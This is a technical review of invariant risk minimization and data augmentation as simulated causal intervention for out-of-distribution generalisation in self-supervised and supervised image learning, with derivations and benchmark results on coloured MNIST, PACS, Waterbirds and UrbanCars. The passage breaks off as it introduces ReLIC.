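# Self-supervised learning that is invariant across environments: data augmentation as simulated intervention, and the evidence from out-of-distribution tests

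## Background: invariance across environments and learning without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The training task comes from the data themselves. For example, the network may have to recognise that two crops come from the same photograph. After training, people keep the encoder, the network that turns an input into a vector called its representation. A small classifier can then learn from these representations using labels. Some self-supervised methods also require invariance, meaning that predictions should stay the same when an irrelevant part of the input changes. Their designers hope that a classifier built on such an encoder will still work on data that look different from the training data.

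In the standard illustration, a training set shows most cows on green pasture and most camels in the desert. A network can get a low training error by sorting green pictures from beige ones, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach. Adding a few beach cows to the training set may not help, because the network can still reach zero training error by using the colour rule and memorising the exceptions (Lopez-Paz, 2026, *Against All Likelihood*).

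An environment is a condition under which somebody collects data, such as a country, a hospital or a year. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of two countries, one where 80% of cow photographs show pasture and one where 90% do. The correlation between "cow" and "green" is strong in both countries but varies between them, which marks it as spurious, meaning that it holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere. The animal's shape goes with the label in both countries. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value while leaving the other mechanisms that generate the data unchanged. Leading the cow onto sand before photographing it would be an intervention on the background S, written do(S = beach). An out-of-distribution (OOD) test measures a model on data from a different distribution than its training data, such as photographs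 of cows on beaches for a classifier trained on cows in pastures.

A small regression problem from the same paper makes the difference exact. The target Y has one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The noise level σ² changes from one environment to the next. A regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. A regression on both inputs gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ²+1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ²+1), so the weight on X₂ is 0.91 when σ² = 10 and 0.95 when σ² = 20. Ordinary training pools the data from all environments and minimises the average error, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Here ERM gives X₂ most of the weight, because using X₂ lowers the error in both environments. Under the intervention do(X₂ = 1,000,000), the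 predictor with two inputs is off by more than 900,000, while the predictor that uses only X₁ is as accurate as before.

### Invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimization

These methods grew out of statistical work on measured variables such as gene activities. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that some subset S* of the candidate predictors determines the target in the same way in every environment: $Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e$, where γ* is non-zero only on S* and the noise has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the predictors in S*. In a linear causal model, the direct causes of Y meet this assumption, provided that no intervention acts on Y itself. Their procedure, invariant causal prediction, tests for every subset of the predictors whether a single regression on that subset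 holds in all environments, then reports only the variables common to all the subsets that pass. A test at level α keeps S* with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever S* is kept, every reported variable belongs to it. The procedure doesn't require knowing which variables the interventions affected. With a single environment, however, the empty set passes the test, so the method identifies no variables.

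That procedure does not carry over to photographs. The number of subsets doubles with every added variable, and a pixel is not a plausible cause of anything. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, therefore learns the variables too. It looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

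Here Φ is the representation, w is the classifier on top of it, and $R^e$ is the average loss in environment e. Minimizing the sum favors accuracy, and the constraint requires that retraining w for any one environment alone would not lower the loss there. A representation that keeps the green background fails this condition because the best classifier uses "green" differently in the two countries.

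Solving the problem exactly is hard, because each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction directly, fixes the classifier as the number 1, and adds a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\bigl\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\rVert^2$$

The gradient shows whether multiplying all the predictions by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the loss in environment e. If it would, 1 is not the optimal classifier there, and the penalty grows. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

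The experiment that made IRM known uses MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label correctly 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

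The penalty can be worked out by hand for this case if label, shape and colour are coded as +1 or −1 and the loss is half the squared error. For a predictor that outputs c times the colour, the gradient is c(c − ρ), where ρ is the average product of colour and label. Since ρ is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, both gradients are zero only when c = 0. For a predictor that outputs c times the shape, the corresponding ρ is 0.5 in both environments, so the penalty is zero at c = 0.5. The penalty therefore allows the predictor to use shape but not colour, as intended.

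Over ten runs, the networks reached these average accuracies:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The ERM network performs far below chance on the test environment because it relies on colour. IRM recovers most of the lost accuracy with only two environments. Its accuracy is still six points below that of a network that never saw colour, so removing colour would have worked better for anyone who already knew it was irrelevant. Arjovsky and colleagues note that data augmentation, the random transformation of training inputs, enforces invariances that people already know, whereas they intended IRM to discover unknown ones.

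### What IRM needs and where it fails

IRM needs a label for every example and a tag for the environment it came from, and the environments must differ in the right respect. Two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them can't show which correlations are stable. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable creates different environments, but it can also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance IRM is meant to find. Researchers make the problem worse by routinely shuffling their data. The handwriting samples behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of MNIST mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would look alike.

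*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model. In this model, some hidden features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, and another $d_e$ nuisance features have means that change with the environment. If the input is a linear function of the hidden features, IRM finds the right predictor when the number of environments exceeds $d_e$. At or below that number, its optimum uses the nuisance features. This is because, with so few environments, there is always some weighted combination of nuisance features for which the best classifier is the same in every environment seen so far. Such a combination satisfies the IRM constraint and lowers the training loss, so it achieves a better objective value than the invariant solution. Each new environment removes one such combination. Photographs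 have very many nuisance features and rarely come with more than a handful of environments, so the condition is hard to meet in practice.

The result for non-linear functions is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the nuisance features near the training environments and uses them everywhere else. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of nuisance features grows, so it looks like an excellent solution. But in a test environment far enough from all the training ones, it behaves like ERM, and if the correlation there reverses strongly enough, it gets almost everything wrong. The proof shows that such predictors exist and score well, but not that training will find one. On the coloured digits, it evidently did not.

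Simplifying IRM to IRMv1 creates a separate problem. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the coloured digits to two bits, shape and colour, and changes only the error rates. Shape now disagrees with the label 10% of the time, while colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% at test time. The test loss is 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor, 0.28 for ERM, which does not enforce invariance, and 0.38 for the IRMv1 solution.

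By symmetry, a predictor in this problem can be described by two numbers, its confidence a when shape and colour agree and its confidence b in the shape when they disagree. The gradient is zero in both environments at a = b = 0.8, which ignores colour. It is also zero at a ≈ 0.96 and b ≈ 0.29, which uses colour and has a lower training loss. Because the gradient is linear in colour's error rate, a predictor with zero gradient at two rates has zero gradient at every rate, so even infinitely many environments of this kind would not rule out the second predictor. All these predictors give the same yes-or-no answers here, so IRMv1's failure affects their confidence but not their accuracy. Still, it fails on a very simple problem that closely resembles the one that motivated the method.

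Controlled comparisons have not favored IRM either. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced a testbed, DomainBed, and trained 45,900 networks on it to compare nine algorithms across seven image datasets under identical conditions. Each dataset consists of several environments; the researchers reserved one for testing, trained on the rest, and repeated this for each environment. When they chose hyperparameters on held-out data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%. Most of that gap comes from a single dataset, DomainNet, and IRM was slightly ahead on two others, so the methods were roughly tied, which counts against IRM because it was meant to outperform ERM.

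The coloured digits are the most informative case. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose hyperparameters without data from the test environment, ERM scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. Using test data to choose them raised the scores to 58.5% and 70.2%. (These are averages over all three choices of test environment, so they are not directly comparable with the 66.9% from the original experiment.) The penalty can therefore work, but finding a setting at which it works required test data that should not be available when choosing hyperparameters.

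Their ERM baseline also beat every previously published result in their comparison. They suspect four reasons: a bigger network, careful tuning, more training data on one of the datasets, and strong data augmentation. On all the datasets except the two derived from MNIST, every algorithm trained on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images, some converted to greyscale. They describe augmentation as "feature removal" because the more a training example is transformed, the more invariant the predictor becomes to that transformation. If the transformations happen to cancel the spurious correlation, OOD accuracy should rise without environment labels or a penalty term.

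Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote both the IRM paper and the benchmark, now writes that the evidence for IRM over ERM "was limited". He attributes this partly to the difficulty of the optimisation and partly to the labels, since a single label carries only a few bits and doesn't identify the mechanism that produced it. There is also no general recipe for choosing environments. Lopez-Paz observes that people mostly make that choice, encoding their beliefs about what is irrelevant when they curate and augment data. He has since proposed extending the idea to language models, where different contexts for the same question would serve as environments and the answer to keep would be whatever the replies share. He presents this as a sketch, not a tested method.

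### Learning without labels

Contrastive learning is the form of self-supervision on which most of the later methods build, and SimCLR is its plainest example. Chen, Kornblith, Norouzi and Hinton published it in 2020. Training takes a batch of N images and applies two random augmentations to each, which yields 2N views. The encoder turns each view into a representation, and a small additional network, the projection head, turns the representation into a vector z. For a view i whose partner from the same image is j, the loss is

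$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\bigl(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\bigl(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\bigr)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, and the sum covers all the other views in the batch. This is a softmax, the usual way of turning scores into probabilities, and the loss is the same one that an ordinary classifier minimises. The "class" to pick out is simply the other view of the same image. In a batch of 4,096 images, each view has one correct partner and 8,190 wrong ones, known as negatives.

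The temperature τ controls how sharply the softmax distinguishes between similarities. If one pair has a similarity of 0.9 and another has 0.8, the closer pair gets about 1.1 times the weight of the other at τ = 1 and about 2.7 times at τ = 0.1. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives that look most like the view in question.

The loss favours an encoder that drops whatever differs between two views of one image, because those differences don't help to match the views. Features that the views share, and that set the image apart from others, are useful, but many of them have nothing to do with the label. For example, two crops of a cow photograph usually contain the same grass, which helps to tell that photograph from a picture of a kitchen. The loss also pushes apart two different photographs of cows, because nothing in the data shows that they belong together.

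The negatives stop the encoder from sending every image to the same vector, where all partners would match perfectly. BYOL, which Grill and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2020, uses no negatives. It trains one network to predict the output of a second network for the other view of the same image. The second network receives no gradients, and its weights are a slowly moving average of the first network's weights. In practice, this asymmetry keeps the representations from collapsing.

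After training, researchers discard the projection head and usually judge the encoder by linear evaluation. They freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its representations with labels, and report the accuracy. A linear classifier can do little more than weigh the features it receives, so a good score means that the encoder's representations already separate the classes in a simple way. This is a problem for OOD questions because the labelled data usually still contain the spurious correlations. If background is easy to read off the representation, the linear classifier can use it just as an ordinary network would, even when the encoder also makes shape available.

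### The test sets

Most of the experiments train on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes; self-supervised methods ignore the labels until linear evaluation. The OOD tests then change different things about the images:

- ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet's validation photographs under 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five severities.
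- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains about 50,000 black-and-white sketches that cover all 1,000 classes.
- ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs of household objects at unusual angles, in unusual places and against varied backgrounds; 113 of its 313 classes overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNetV2 is a fresh set of photographs whose makers followed the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, so the shift is small.
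- PACS shows seven classes in four styles (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch), and the usual test is to train on three styles and predict on the fourth.
- Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds on new backgrounds, with 95% of the waterbirds in the training set over water and 95% of the landbirds over land.

Papers usually report ImageNet-C results as mean corruption error. For each kind of corruption, the model's error rates are summed over the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an old network used as the reference. The score is the mean of these ratios over the 15 kinds, as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet itself scores 100. On Waterbirds, the most important measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst, because a model can have high average accuracy and still misclassify most waterbirds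 on land.

A good score means different things on these test sets. Blur is both a common augmentation and one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so a gain there may only reflect training on similar images. Waterbirds is much closer to the example of the cow on the beach, because it tests whether a model can still classify a bird against an unusual background.

IRM's objective contains $R^e$, the average loss in environment e. Computing it requires a label y for every image and the index e of its environment, and unlabelled photographs from the internet have neither. SimCLR uses the identity of the image in place of y, although predicting that identity is not the task people eventually care about. There is no obvious replacement for e. The most common approach is to treat augmentations as if they were interventions on the irrelevant part of the image. ReLIC, for example, does this and penalises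 any difference between the predictions under different augmentations.

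## Choosing augmentations that act like interventions

Recolouring a photograph doesn't change the scene it shows, so the claim that augmentation can simulate an intervention needs an argument. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2021) gives one for supervised learning, and self-supervised methods rely on it too.

### The causal graph

The graph starts with a hidden common cause, or confounder, c. For cows and camels it could be the country: a photographer in Switzerland is more likely to meet a cow and also more likely to be standing on grass. The confounder influences both the label y, here the animal, and the environment d, here the landscape. The environment then determines some features of the picture, $h_d$, such as the colours and textures of the ground. The label determines others, $h_y$, such as the animal's shape. The image x combines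 the two:

$$d := f_D(c), \quad y := f_Y(c), \quad h_d := f_{H_d}(d), \quad h_y := f_{H_y}(y), \quad x := f_X(h_d, h_y)$$

Other papers usually call $h_d$ style and $h_y$ content. The graph has no arrow between the landscape and the animal, and the two correlate only through the path d ← c → y. In their conference slides, Ilse and colleagues apply the same graph to medical images, with geographical location as the confounder, the hospital as the environment, and the disease as the label. The hospital affects the colour of an image, and the disease affects the morphology of what the image shows.

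Suppose half the photographs come from Switzerland, where 90% show cows and 90% show grass, and half from Egypt, where both figures are 10%. Animal and ground are independent within each country. But in the pooled data, 50% of the photographs show grass and 41% show a cow on grass, so a photograph with grass shows a cow 82% of the time. Choosing the ground for every photograph by coin toss would break this link by removing the arrow from c to d. Photographs with grass would then show a cow 50% of the time, as would those with any other ground: p(y | do(d)) = p(y).

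Augmentation changes the finished images and leaves d unchanged. It replaces $h_d$ with a random value ξ, which amounts to a noise intervention, do($h_d$ = ξ). Because ξ is drawn independently of the label y, a network can't use it to predict the animal and has to use the animal's shape.

The randomisation must be thorough, though. If the program replaces the ground in only half the pictures, grass still appears with a cow 66% of the time. The same applies to hue, which is an angle on the colour wheel. Adding a random angle from the full circle gives a uniform result whatever the original hue, but a shift of at most 20° leaves red and green, which are 120° apart, easy to distinguish.

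Ilse and colleagues state the condition for a valid substitution as an equation:

$$\mathrm{aug}\bigl(f_X(h_d, h_y)\bigr) = f_X\bigl(\mathrm{do}(h_d),\, h_y\bigr)$$

Augmenting a finished picture must give the same result as intervening on the style before the picture is made, while leaving the content unchanged. The paper calls this property intervention-augmentation equivariance. Recolouring a whole photograph also recolours the cow, which does no harm as long as the cow's colour is unrelated to the label.

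### The selection algorithm

Nobody can check this equation directly, because $h_d$ and $h_y$ are hidden. As a measurable substitute, Ilse and colleagues look for augmentations that make it hard to tell which environment an image came from. Their algorithm, Select Data Augmentation (SDA), begins with ten candidates: brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, rotation, translation, scaling, shearing, and vertical and horizontal flips.

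1. Divide the images from the training environments into a training set and a validation set.
2. For each candidate in turn, train a network to predict the environment d from the image x while applying that augmentation to the training images. Record the network's accuracy on the validation set.
3. Average the accuracy over five random seeds and select the augmentation with the lowest average, together with any others that lie within its standard error.

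An ordinary classifier then learns the real task by ERM on images transformed with the selected augmentations. The procedure needs no data from the test environment, and it selects the augmentations without using the label y.

The table gives average accuracy on the held-out environments of three image datasets. Rotated MNIST contains digits at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, and each angle is one environment. The coloured digits are those Arjovsky and colleagues used for IRM. For PACS, the classifier was an AlexNet pre-trained on ImageNet. CDANN trains an encoder to stop an opposing network from identifying the environment, REx penalises differences in loss between environments, and JigSaw adds the task of reassembling shuffled image tiles.

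| Dataset | ERM | Best rival method | SDA | All candidate augmentations at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 85.7% | 88.3% (CDANN) | 95.9% | 70.5% |
| Coloured MNIST | 17.1% | 68.7% (REx) | 74.1% | 65.4% |
| PACS | 67.1% | 73.4% (JigSaw) | 74.9% | 58.8% |

On the rotated digits, SDA selected rotation, and the classifier then trained on digits turned by any angle from 0° to 359°. This range includes the test angle, so the augmentation effectively put the test environment into the training data. The condition doesn't hold exactly here either, since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

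On the coloured digits, SDA selected hue and translation and reached 74.1% accuracy, close to the ceiling of 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues got 73.0% from a network trained on grey images, so randomising the colour worked about as well as deleting it. IRM and REx scored lower, even though their hyperparameters were tuned on test data.

PACS is the most realistic of the three. SDA picked the four colour changes, and most of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%. Accuracy on photographs rose by less than one point. On cartoons, JigSaw remained ahead, with 71.7% against SDA's 68.5%.

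On the coloured digits, the selection step has a very weak signal to work with. Colour agrees with shape in 65% of images in one training environment and 70% in the other, so even the best possible classifier would identify the environment correctly only 52.5% of the time. Hiding the colour completely can lower that accuracy by just 2.5 points, to chance.

The last column of the table shows that selection matters. Applying every candidate at once lowered accuracy by 25.4 points on the rotated digits, 8.7 on the coloured ones and 16.1 on PACS, where the result was worse than with no augmentation. Random rotation alone greatly lowered accuracy on PACS. Ilse and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifier normally relies on animals and people being upright. Rotating a horse doesn't change its label, so checking that a transformation preserves the label is not enough to tell whether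 it will help.

Their experiment with synthetic data is more encouraging about the effect of augmenting the wrong features. They trained a linear regression on five style features and five content features, using random noise as the augmentation. When they added noise to all five style features, the error matched that of a regression trained only on content features. Adding noise to content features raised the error, but it stayed below that of plain ERM as long as at least three style features also received noise.

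### Which causal structures allow the substitution

In the graph above, the label causes the image. In other prediction problems, the input causes the label, or the graph combines both directions. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, define a broad class of environment shifts. In this class, some hidden factors Z affect the input and correlate with the label without causing it, and only the distribution of the confounder behind that correlation changes between environments. They prove that exactly three families of graphs fit this description.

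| Structure | Example | What a predictor that ignores Z achieves in a new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: the label causes the input | Diagnosing eye disease from retinal photographs when clinics differ in lighting | Its loss changes only with the proportions of the labels |
| Confounded descendant: the input contains causes and effects of the label | Predicting disease from many medical tests that also depend on patient demographics | It stays optimal |
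| Confounded outcome: the input causes the label, and the confounder affects the label too | Predicting whether readers will judge a review helpful, when the writer's mood correlates with the readers' | No guarantee without further assumptions |

In the anti-causal case, suppose the disease affects 5% of patients in the training clinics and 10% in a new one. Errors on sick patients then count twice as much in the average loss, and errors on healthy patients count about 0.95 times as much. Nothing else changes, so the predictor remains nearly optimal when the shift in prevalence is small.

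Wang and Veitch also define "label-preserving" precisely. X(z) is the input that would have resulted if Z had taken the value z. A transformation t preserves the label if, for each X(z), there is some z′ with t(X(z)) = X(z′). Brightening a retinal photograph must therefore give an image that the camera would have taken of the same eye in a brighter room. A transformation that changes the number of broken blood vessels does not preserve the label.

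Their theorem assumes a set of such transformations that can produce every possible value of Z. If a model learns from the original images under the hard constraint that φ(x) = φ(t(x)) for every t in the set, it recovers the most accurate of the predictors that ignore Z. The theorem covers all three structures, so someone who knows the right transformations doesn't need to know the graph. IRM, by contrast, suits the confounded-descendant structure, and typically no representation satisfies its constraint in the other two.

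Simply adding augmented images to the training set requires one more assumption. Given Z and the part of the input that Z cannot affect, the rest of the input must provide no further information about the label. A lesion that shows only under bright light would break this assumption, because its appearance depends on both the disease and the lighting together. A network trained on augmented photographs might still use the lesion, which the hard constraint would forbid. Self-supervised losses that compare two views of an image are closer to the constraint than to plain augmentation.

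The requirement for every value of Z is much harder to meet. Wang and Veitch concede that a complete list is impossible in general because nobody knows what Z contains.

### How many transformations suffice

The list can be shorter than that theorem suggests. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, assume that the label depends on the input only through an unknown causal feature g(X), such as an animal's shape:

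$$Y = m(g(X), \eta), \qquad \eta \text{ independent of } g(X)$$

The function m and the distribution of the noise η must be the same in all environments, while the distribution of X may change freely. A transformation T is causally invariant if g(T(x)) = g(x) for every x. The paper proves that the best predictor based on g(X) in a single environment also has the lowest worst-case loss across all environments that fit the model. It also proves that such predictors can be found without knowing g, by minimising the worst loss over all causally invariant transformations.

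The third theorem requires invariance only to what the paper calls a causal essential set of transformations, rather than to all of them. A set qualifies if, for any two inputs with the same causal feature, applying finitely many of its transformations in succession turns one into the other. For example, a predictor h that is invariant to one-degree rotation is invariant to all 360 whole-degree rotations. If T rotates an image by one degree and h(x) = h(T(x)) for every image x, then the same holds for the rotated image, so h(x) = h(T(T(x))), and so on for further rotations. Minimising the ordinary loss in one environment, subject to invariance to a causal essential set, gives exactly the predictors from the first theorem.

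Invariance therefore depends on which inputs the transformations can connect. Repeatedly swapping grass for sand, for example, never produces an image of a cow in a kitchen. The argument also requires representations to be exactly equal at every step. If training allows them to differ by up to ε per degree of rotation, the representation of an upside-down image can differ from that of the original by 180ε. In practice, a penalty therefore works better with large transformations than with a chain of tiny ones.

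The practical algorithm, RICE, adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on the largest difference between the prediction for an image and the predictions for its transformed copies. Wang and colleagues tested it on a ten-class version of the coloured digits, with each coloured image paired with its plain original. RICE reached 96.9%. ERM had the same plain images in its training set but scored 13.3%, little better than guessing. This is probably because a network trained without the penalty can learn one rule for plain digits and another for coloured ones, since its loss doesn't use the pairing.

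Their PACS experiment separates the effect of the penalty from that of the extra images. The transformed copies came from CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate pictures from one style to another. Plain ERM averaged 85.5%, ERM with the CycleGAN images 85.7%, and RICE 88.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from comparing the copies with their originals. The 85.5% comes from the DomainBed study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, however, so differences in tuning may account for part of the gap. On VLCS, a collection of four photographic datasets, RICE led by less, with 79.3% against 78.5% for IRM and 77.5% for ERM.

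### Whether an incomplete set can do harm

In practice, a set of augmentations will miss some spurious features. Wang and Veitch hold that label-preserving augmentation will not hurt generalisation even then. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim for linear models. The setting is Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the true causal effect and the remainder ξ is correlated with X because of a hidden confounder. An augmentation G is outcome-invariant if f(Gx) = f(x).

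Under that condition, augmented data have exactly the same distribution as data from a system in which an actual intervention had applied G to X. The recorded label remains correct because the intervention would not have changed f. The paper calls this a soft intervention because it changes how X is generated without fixing its value.

The theorem assumes a linear system, Gaussian variables and unlimited data. A predictor's excess error is its error under interventions on X minus the error of f itself. ERM with outcome-invariant augmentation never has a larger excess error than plain ERM, and has a smaller one only if the augmentation perturbs features that correlate with ξ.

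For example, let Y = X₁ + C, where C is the hidden confounder, and let X₂ = C + noise, with X₁, C and the noise independent and of variance 1. The causal weight on X₂ is zero, but regression gives it 0.5. Adding random noise of variance 8 to X₂ during training cuts the weight to 0.1. Adding the same noise to a feature unrelated to C would leave the weight on X₂ at 0.5.

Suppose there is a second spurious feature, X₃ = C + independent noise. Without augmentation, the regression gives X₂ and X₃ a weight of 1/3 each. If the augmentation randomises only X₂, the weight on X₂ falls to 0.05 and the weight on X₃ rises to 0.47. The total error under interventions falls from 0.67 to 0.50, consistent with the theorem's guarantee that augmentation never makes this total worse. But because X₃ now has more weight, the predictor will have a larger error than it did without augmentation in an environment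 where only X₃ changes.

Akbar and colleagues also propose a way to make a weak augmentation more effective. They treat its random parameter, such as the angle of rotation, much like an instrumental variable, which economists use as a source of variation that affects the outcome only through X. Their regression minimises a loss based on this variable plus α times the ordinary loss. In the linear Gaussian case, the resulting predictor has the lowest worst-case error over augmentations with up to 1/α + 1 times the original variance, or 11 times for α = 0.1. They tested the method on an optical device in which a hidden pair of lights disturbed both the camera image and the sensor reading to be predicted. Augmentation lowered the error relative to ERM, and the new regression lowered it further.

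### Learning from a limited number of imperfect pairs

The theorems so far assume exact transformations, but a crop can cut off a bird's head along with the background. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT* (Geometric Robustness Invariant Training), study what a learner can do with finitely many such imperfect pairs. They keep a pre-trained encoder φ fixed and compute the difference $\delta_j = \phi(x_j) - \phi(x'_j)$ between the representations of each pair's two members. They then average $\delta_j\delta_j^\top$ over the k pairs, find the r directions in which the differences are largest, and remove these directions from all representations before training a classifier.

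The guarantee rests on two main assumptions. The representation must contain a linear subspace whose relationship to the label is the same in every environment. In addition, each difference must consist of a genuine change in the unstable directions plus independent random noise that is equally strong in all directions, and the genuine changes must together cover every unstable direction. If r is at least the true number of unstable directions and there are enough pairs, the loss due to estimation error is at most of the order of

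$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{g}} + \frac{\sigma^2}{g}\right)\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

up to a term for the desired confidence. Here σ² is the noise variance, d is now the dimension of the representation, and g is the strength of the genuine signal in the direction that the pairs cover least. Four times as many pairs halve this error. Thousands of pairs that all vary the lighting don't help with the background, however, because g stays near zero. If r is too small and the classifier uses a direction that remains, there are environments in which it gets almost everything wrong.

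Bai and colleagues also analyse the more common penalty on the squared difference between paired predictions. It shrinks the classifier's weights along every direction in which the pairs differ, including those where the difference is only noise. A strong penalty therefore suppresses useful features, while a weak one leaves the classifier sensitive to spurious ones.

The experiments used representations from CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions. With 256 pairs of digits in both colours, test accuracy on the coloured digits was 17.0% for ERM, 57.2% with the prediction penalty and 67.9% with GRIT. On Waterbirds, 240 pairs raised worst-group accuracy from 52.7% to 66.8% with the prediction penalty and 70.1% with GRIT. Group labels helped more than pairs on this dataset. GroupDRO, which uses the labels to minimise the loss of the worst group, reached 79.8% without pairs, and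 adding GRIT raised this by only two points.

UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car, shows the problem of incomplete coverage in real images:

| Pairs for GRIT | Accuracy when the background shifts | Accuracy when the object shifts | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| 256 varying the background | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
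| 256 varying the object | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |
| 128 of each | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |

Background pairs improved worst-group performance but reduced performance by almost eight points when the object shifted, the same pattern as in the regression with X₂ and X₃. This weakens the claim that label-preserving augmentation can do no harm, because an augmentation that removes one shortcut may make the classifier rely more on another.

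### When colour is part of the label

Wang and Veitch warn that recolouring a bird may turn it into a different species. A similar problem arises if a grower wants to sort tomatoes into ripe and unripe using photographs from two farms. Suppose one farm photographs mostly ripe tomatoes under warm lamps, and the other photographs mostly unripe ones in daylight. Randomising the hue would hide the spurious tint of the light, but it would also hide the colour that helps distinguish ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

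Suppose also that at both farms a tomato's own colour agrees with its ripeness in 95% of pictures, its size agrees with its ripeness in 70%, and nothing else helps predict ripeness. Applying a random hue from the full colour wheel removes the lamp's tint, but also the tomato's colour, because both are in the same pixels. The best possible accuracy drops from at least 95% to 70%. The equation of Ilse and colleagues fails because no intervention on the lamps alone makes a ripe tomato blue. The conditions g(T(x)) = g(x) and f(Gx) = f(x) fail for the same reason.

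A contrastive loss would build this mistake into the encoder, because it trains the encoder to give red and green copies of one tomato the same representation. To the extent that training succeeds, a linear classifier added later can't recover the colour, however many labels the grower provides.

SDA would not prevent the error and might well cause it. Randomising the hue hides the effect of the lamps, which makes the farms harder to tell apart, and no step checks whether the images still show ripeness. SDA would even select an augmentation that painted every picture solid grey, because the environment classifier could then only guess, so people have to keep such augmentations off the list of candidates.

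A narrower transformation would be safer. The grower could recolour only the background, or vary the tint within the range of real lamps, provided that a green tomato never comes out red. Even the crude version could be worthwhile if a third farm had lighting so misleading that an ordinary classifier classified only half the tomatoes correctly.

The grower can't tell which situation they are in from accuracy on the training farms. Accuracy falls when hue randomisation destroys the tomato's colour, but it also fell from 87.4% to 72.1% on the coloured digits, where the augmentation was working as intended. The two cases differ because the tomato's colour agrees with its ripeness equally often at both farms, whereas the digit's colour agrees with its label more often in one environment than in the other. Comparing those rates requires labels and environment tags.

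## ReLIC: the same prediction under every augmentation

Unlike IRM, ReLIC doesn't need a label and an environment tag for every image. It uses the image's identity as the label and a randomly chosen pair of augmentations as the environment. Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2021), which gave it its name. ReLIC trains an encoder contrastively, much as SimCLR does, but also penalizes predictions that change with the augmentation. Mitrovic and colleagues claim that this penalty provides a guarantee that contrastive learning lacks, and that the resulting representations work better on corrupted and unusual images.

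### Content, style and interventions

In ReLIC's causal graph, an image X has two hidden causes, content C and style S. Only content causes the labels $Y_1, \dots, Y_T$ of whatever tasks people later want to solve. If the task is to tell dogs from giraffes, the parts of the animals are content, and the background, lighting and camera lens are style. C and S are connected only through the image they both cause, so they are statistically independent.

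It follows from this graph that changing the style leaves the relation between content and label as it was:

$$p^{do(S=s)}(Y_t \mid C) = p(Y_t \mid C) \qquad \text{for every style } s$$

A classifier that could read C directly would therefore work as well on a giraffe in a car park as on one in the savannah. Since C is hidden, ReLIC looks for a representation f(X) that has the same property.

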